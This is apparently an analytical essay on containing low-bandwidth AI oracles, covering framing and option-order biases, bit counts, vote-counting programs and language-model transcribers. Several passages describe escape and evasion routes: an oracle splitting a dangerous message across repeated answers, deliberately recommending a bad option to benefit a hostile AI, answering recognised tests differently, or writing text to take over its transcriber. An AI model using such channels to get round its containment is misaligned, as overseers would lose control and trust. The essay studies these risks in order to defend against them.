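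The reasoning models in that study often expressed doubt while working through a problem but still gave a definite answer. *Answering the Unanswerable Is to Err Knowingly* (2025) reports that such models can register internally that a problem has no solution without saying so. Recording only a one-word answer would miss even the doubts that the models put in writing.

A model's confidence isn't a good sign of whether a question is faulty either. *Two Axes of LLM Abstention* (2026) tested five models on 1,000 real questions from Reddit, half of them based on a false assumption. Confidence correctly distinguished a sound question from a faulty one between 49% and 58% of the time, where guessing would score 50%. Asking directly about the assumption worked only slightly better for one of the best models, Qwen2.5-7B, which gave sound questions an average score of 0.93 and faulty ones 0.84.

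The manager could still ask "Has reactor 2 ever leaked?" before asking about repairs. The system could then reject the assumption by answering "no", but it may get this first question wrong. Wang, Shwartz and Gonen (2026), in *Don't 'Well, Actually' Me Unless You Know What You're Talking About*, found that methods that catch more false assumptions tend to do worse on ordinary questions, because their fact-checking also rejects true assumptions. If reactor 2 really were leaking, such a mistake could lead the manager to think there was nothing to repair.

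## Does restricting an oracle to bits or fixed options remove framing effects?

An oracle that answers "no" to the question about the leak that never happened misleads the plant manager while still giving a permitted answer. A model that favours the first option or the word "no" can mislead in the same way. These faults affect which permitted answer the oracle gives, whereas the argument for a low-bandwidth oracle is about which answers it can give. Showing that a short list also protects against framing, meaning how someone words a question and lays out its options, would take a separate argument. Much of that argument has to be inference, because the papers on oracles are about ideal systems and the experiments on framing use ordinary language models.

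### What a biased choice cannot do

Armstrong and O'Rourke (2017), in *Safe Uses of AI Oracles*, protect the questioner with a list L that leaves out any answer that would lead to the oracle's release. Whether the oracle weighs the evidence perfectly, picks at random or always takes the first item, its answer still comes from L. A one-word answer also has no room for a persuasive essay. Evidence that models lean toward certain answers or are affected by option order therefore doesn't count against the claim that a short answer can do little harm by persuasion.

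Restricting an oracle to a fixed list of answers is only as safe as the answers on the list. Armstrong and O'Rourke describe the permitted answers as known or strongly suspected to be safe, and they call it highly unlikely, rather than impossible, that a "yes" or "no" would lead to the oracle's release.

An oracle could also do harm by deliberately choosing a bad option. In the discussion under *Contest*, a commenter imagined that a hostile AI is about to appear and that one of the listed courses of action would stop it. If the hostile AI would give the oracle the maximum reward after taking over, the oracle would maximize its reward by recommending a different one. It wouldn't need a clever message, because people already trust its choice. Short episodes reduce the danger, since the hostile AI would have to take over before the episode ended.

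### Where framing gets in

Restricting an oracle to bits or fixed options limits its output, but doesn't remove framing effects that enter through the question and the list of options. In an extreme case, suppose a model always chooses the first of two options and the questioner tosses a coin to decide their order. The answer then carries one bit of information, all of it about the coin toss.

Armstrong's ideal oracle wouldn't show these biases. Let V(o) be the reward it expects for naming option o. If the reward depends only on what the option means and on what happens later, reordering the options leaves every V(o) unchanged, so the oracle picks the same option in every order unless two or more tie for the highest V. Changing the labels or reversing the question makes no difference either, as long as the payoffs stay attached to the same content.

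The length of the answer plays no part in this reasoning. The counterfactual oracle, the other design in Armstrong and O'Rourke's paper, shows this well because its answers can be as long as people like. Suppose the oracle has to forecast F, a company's share price in three months, by giving a number o. In the rare cases where a chance event hides the forecast from everyone, an automatic system waits for the real price and then gives the oracle a reward of −(F − o)². The expected penalty is

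E[(F − o)²] = Var(F) + (E[F] − o)².

The oracle can change only the second term, so it does best by naming the expected price. The calculation doesn't use any English sentences. Armstrong and O'Rourke also let the questioner ask for many numbers at once by adding up the rewards.

This oracle has no reason to respond to wording, even when it gives long answers. Huang found that when a language model must reply "yes" or "no", some of its answers depend heavily on wording. So the reward that defines the ideal oracle's question protects it from framing, and a prompted language model lacks that reward even when its answers are short.

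Framing could affect even an ideal oracle if it has to work out its reward, which Armstrong and O'Rourke allow for goals that people can recognise but not define. The oracle will look for clues to the reward, and the wording of a message or the order of a list may be one. If Alice tends to put the kind of answer she likes at the top, the oracle can use the order to help predict how she will judge the result.

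The people who decide the reward can also be biased. If the judges in the research-project example slightly favor whatever the oracle chose, every possible choice gains equally and the oracle's answer stays the same. But if they favor projects with confident summaries, the oracle earns the most reward by naming one of those.

Exact ties between answers may also be more common than they sound. Suppose Alice will invest enough in whichever of two companies the oracle names to make that company finish first. Either answer then earns the full reward, so the order in which the options are printed could decide which company gets the money.

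*Unbiased Canonical Set-Valued Oracles Via Lattice Theory* (2026) examines the general problem of predictions that can affect their own outcomes. A predictor scored on what actually happens can choose among several self-fulfilling answers, and requiring a prediction to remain true after it is announced usually leaves more than one candidate. The paper proposes returning a set of answers instead, which shrinks to the ordinary single estimate when the prediction doesn't affect the outcome. Returning a set would remove the arbitrary choice, but it takes more bits. Four options have 15 non-empty subsets, so such an answer could carry 3.9 bits instead of two.

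### Could training supply the missing reward?

A defender of the proposal could reply that developers can give a language model the reward it lacks. They would ask it questions whose outcomes they can check, shuffle the options and reward each answer according to its content. A model whose answers depended on the order would then lose reward. Similar training has already made some models less sensitive to order.

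However, training on outcomes would strongly discourage order effects on clear questions but barely discourage them on close ones, where models change their answers most often. Suppose one option has a 90% chance of being right and the other 10%. A model that lets a random order decide is right half the time, so it loses 40 percentage points compared with always choosing the better option. If the chances are 51% and 49%, it loses only one point.

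A mistake between two nearly equal options does little harm on a single question, provided the options really are nearly equal given everything the model knows. But the errors don't average out over many questions if the same person always lists the options in the same way. With an order effect of 31 percentage points, like Llama 4 Maverick's on arms control, the order would change the number of recommendations for a given option by about 310 over 1,000 similar requests.

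Questions whose outcomes nobody can check pose a bigger difficulty. Armstrong and O'Rourke give the example of asking whether a medical treatment will work. Their counterfactual oracle has an incentive to answer this well only if people actually test the treatment whenever the answer stays hidden, and some questions can't be tested at all.

Friedl, Ward and colleagues (2026), in *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge*, study this problem using diagrams that show which facts influence which others. In one example, an AI answers questions about weather reports that contain temperature, rainfall and wind speed but not sunshine. Sunshine affects these measurements, so the AI may be able to infer whether the sun was out. Its developers have no record of sunshine, so they can't directly reward correct answers about it. They can only train the AI on the quantities in the reports and hope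 that it will be equally honest about the rest.

Two kinds of AI would do equally well in that training. One reports what it believes about the weather, and the other predicts which answer the developers would mark as correct. Their answers are the same as long as the developers' marks are accurate, but can differ on questions where the developers would be wrong.

Friedl and colleagues prove that no training strategy based only on feedback about behaviour is certain to produce an honest AI, even if all the feedback is correct. Shortening answers to one word doesn't avoid this problem, because an answer in their model already gives only the value of one variable.

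The theorem is narrower than the paper's title suggests. It rules out certainty but doesn't show that a dishonest AI is the more likely result. It applies to idealised systems that respond optimally to any change in their environment, and it doesn't cover methods that examine a model's internal workings.

The paper's result has a worrying implication for framing, though this goes beyond what the paper proves. The wording of a question shouldn't affect how people mark the answer when they can look up the outcome. Otherwise they have to rely on their impressions, and Krosnick's review shows that wording and order affect people's answers. An AI that predicts the marks would learn to reproduce these effects. It could answer every reversed question with a known outcome consistently, while its answers to questions that nobody can check still depended on the framing.

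Some researchers are trying to give a predictor a better objective. *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (2026) describes a system that tries to approximate the probabilities an ideal reasoner would assign to each statement given the evidence. It treats "someone claimed X" and "X is true" as separate statements, which is meant to stop it from merely imitating what people say.

An ideal reasoner's probabilities for a claim and its denial add up to 1, so it would have no bias toward "yes" or "no". The paper's guarantees both assume enough computation. The system's probabilities approach the ideal ones for statements people can observe to be true or false. The guarantee is weaker for unobservable statements, where the system correctly estimates only whether the ideal probability falls inside a given interval. These results are promising for a system designed and trained this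 way, but they don't apply to an ordinary language model told to answer in one word.

### How much of the bit is left?

A yes/no answer can carry one bit, but it carries a full bit about the facts only if "yes" and "no" are equally likely to be true and the oracle is always right. Suppose instead that a model says "yes" to 95% of true statements and 30% of false ones, with equal numbers of each. It says "yes" 62.5% of the time overall. The information its answer gives about the truth of a statement is

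h(0.625) − ½ [h(0.95) + h(0.30)] = 0.954 − 0.584 = 0.37 bits,

where h(x) = −x log₂ x − (1 − x) log₂ (1 − x). The first term is how uncertain the answer is before the model gives it. The second is how uncertain the answer would still be, on average, to someone who already knew whether the statement was true.

The model is right 82.5% of the time, but its answer provides little more than a third of a bit of information. Because the model leans toward "yes", its "no" answers are right 93% of the time and its "yes" answers only 76%, so a reader who knows about the lean should trust a "no" more.

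Now suppose the questioner sometimes asks whether a claim is true and sometimes whether it is false, and the model has the same rates for both wordings, so it says "yes" to "Is it false?" for 95% of false claims and 30% of true ones. The table gives the results in terms of the original claim. The last row is for a reader who sees the verdict but doesn't know which wording produced it.

| Wording | Supports true claims | Supports false claims | Information about the claim |
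|---|---|---|---|
| "Is it true?" | 95% | 30% | 0.37 bits |
| "Is it false?" | 70% | 5% | 0.37 bits |
| Either, equally often, unknown to the reader | 82.5% | 17.5% | 0.33 bits |

A verdict in favour of the claim is right 76% of the time under the first wording and 93% under the second. Someone who receives only the verdict can't tell which figure applies.

Such a reader is equally likely to see a verdict for or against the claim, so the verdict has one bit of uncertainty. Whether the claim is true accounts for 0.33 bits of it. Once the truth is known, the wording accounts for another 0.09 bits, and neither explains the remaining 0.58. Limiting the oracle to one bit caps the total but doesn't guarantee that any of it reflects the truth.

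A questioner who records the wording and knows the model's rates on similar questions can recover the 0.04 bits lost between the first two rows and the last.

### Counting votes inside the box

Corrections such as averaging over option orders need several answers to the same question, which seems to conflict with a limit on how many bits the oracle can send. With four options, each answer carries up to two bits, so an oracle asked in four orders can send up to eight if someone reads every answer.

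Armstrong and O'Rourke warn about this kind of addition. In their example, people trust no message longer than five bits but have a question with 1,024 possible answers, which needs ten bits. They could ask one oracle for the first five bits and another for the last five. This is safe if they can check and reward the first half before asking for the second. If they can check the answer only once both halves are in, each oracle could supply half of a dangerous message and expect a large reward when people read the whole, even if every answer in L is safe on its own.

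Asking one question with its options in four different orders creates the same situation, because the outcome that decides the reward may not be known for a year. Four answers, each chosen from four options, can form any of 4⁴ = 256 sequences. That is enough to encode a six-bit message, the length of the dangerous message in Armstrong's example of Alice and Eve.

The solution is to have a simple program inside the box translate each letter back into the option it stood for, add up the votes and release only the winner. The four runs might still coordinate, but together they could only choose one of four permitted answers. The table shows how much information could get out under different rules.

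| What leaves the box | Possible outputs | Maximum bits |
|---|---|---|
| All four answers, in sequence | 256 | 8.0 |
| The number of votes for each option | 35 | 5.1 |
| The winner, and whether the vote was unanimous | 8 | 3.0 |
| The winner, or "undecided" | 5 | 2.3 |
| The winner only | 4 | 2.0 |

The last two rules differ by only a third of a bit, and the extra output is worth having. If the program releases "undecided" whenever fewer than three of the four answers agree, the questioner learns that the order may have mattered. Releasing only the winner hides this and requires a rule for breaking ties.

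The same method works for yes/no questions. Huang's eight balanced versions of a question give eight answers of one bit each. A program that releases only "for", "against" or "undecided" reduces the maximum information released from 8 bits to 1.58. GPT-5.6-Luna often affirmed both a question and its opposite, so the program would probably return "undecided" for it on many close dilemmas. That is more useful than a confident answer that depends on which version of the question someone asked.

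This fix requires little trust because the program that applies it only looks up letters and adds numbers. Nobody can persuade it, and people can check every line of its code. The program must discard any reply that isn't a permitted letter, and it should release its result at a fixed time so that the oracle can't send information through delays.

### Checking one oracle against another

*Risks and mitigation strategies for Oracle AI* proposes putting the same question to several oracles that can't communicate. To deceive people, they would all have to give the same false answer. This is a reasonable defence when an answer can be almost anything, but it is weaker when the oracles choose from a short list of options. A yes/no question has only one false answer, so two oracles that lie or make a mistake on it always agree.

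Suppose two oracles are each wrong on 17.5% of questions and their errors are independent. On yes/no questions, they give the same wrong answer about 3% of the time. If they choose from 1,000 options and their errors are spread evenly over the wrong ones, this falls to about 0.003%. Errors from framing are unlikely to be independent, since two models with a bias toward "no" will tend to make the same mistakes. A shorter list makes persuasion harder, but it also makes agreement between oracles weaker evidence that their answer is correct.

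The same paper also proposes a method better suited to short answers. People ask only questions they could solve themselves with enough time, then thoroughly check a random sample of the answers. The paper suggests that about a thousand checks would give a good estimate of the oracle's trustworthiness. The sample has to be chosen after the oracle has answered, because an oracle that recognised a test might answer it differently.

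An error rate estimated from questions that people can solve would include errors from framing, especially if the questioner chose the wording and option order at random. The estimate would apply only to those questions, so it could understate the effect of framing on harder ones.

### Letting the model answer in its own words

Another fix is to remove the answer words and labels. Huang gave models a dilemma with two courses of action and asked what they would do, without listing possible replies. One version of the prompt told them not to answer with "yes", "no" or a letter. Two other language models, from different families, then classified each reply as choosing the cost-benefit course, choosing the rule-following course or not clearly committing to either.

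The two judges agreed on 99.3% of the replies that both scored. All 159 disagreements were about whether the model had committed to a choice, and the judges never recorded opposite choices for the 22,471 replies that both considered committed. Huang also tested the judges for bias by swapping the order of their options (2,257 comparisons) and by using neutral labels (1,123 comparisons). Neither change reversed a verdict.

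Huang checked 120 replies, chosen to include many borderline cases. When Huang and a judge both considered a reply committed, they agreed on which course it chose, with one exception across the two judges. They agreed less often on whether a reply had committed at all, at 88% and 78% for the two judges. A third output for unclear replies is therefore necessary, and its boundary depends somewhat on the judge.

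The agreement shows that models can read each other's decisions reliably. It doesn't show that the decisions were right, which would be hard to establish for moral dilemmas, or prove that the method is better than a balanced set of short questions. Huang compared the transcribed choices with stances from the rating scales and with stances from balanced yes/no questions, and the typical correlation was 0.87 in both cases. Someone who balances the short questions properly may get much the same result without free text.

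Allowing free-text answers also leaves the question's framing in place, because the model still reads someone's description of the situation and the available options. If that description assumes that a reactor has leaked, the model may be able to object more easily when it isn't limited to "yes" or "no", but a transcriber that can record only "repaired" or "not repaired" would discard the objection.

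### Could the reasoning stay inside too?

A low-bandwidth oracle could answer in free text without defeating its purpose, as long as people don't read the text. The oracle could write its reasoning and decision inside the box, where a second model would turn the decision into one of three outputs, such as "for", "against" and "unclear". Only that output, at most 1.58 bits, would leave the box. This arrangement is an inference from Huang's method, and Huang didn't test it as a way to contain an AI.

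Even if the oracle wrote a text that gave it full control of the transcriber, the limit on bits would hold, because the transcriber could still release only one of the three outputs. This requires software outside both models to enforce the list, and a transcriber with no internet access, no other tools and no memory that lasts beyond the question. Engineers reopen the channel if they later read the stored text to investigate a fault or use it to train another model.

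A transcriber requires more trust than a simple vote counter, which is only a few lines of code. People have to trust a language model to report the oracle's decision correctly after reading text that the oracle may have written to mislead it. Huang's figure of 99.3% comes from models that had no reason to deceive the judges, so it is weak evidence of how well the judges would handle deliberate manipulation.

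Using two transcribers from different model families, and releasing a verdict only if they agree, would help. In Huang's data, this rule would have released a verdict for all but 2.5% of the replies. It protects less well against an oracle that can write text that fools both. One of the judges in Huang's study also came from the same company as several of the models it judged.

People would normally check a transcriber by reading the original text, but the box is there to prevent that. They could test the transcriber beforehand on replies from weaker models whose writing is safe to read, including some told to mislead it. This would reveal careless mistakes and whether simple tricks fool it, but not how it responds to an oracle much more persuasive than any model in the test.
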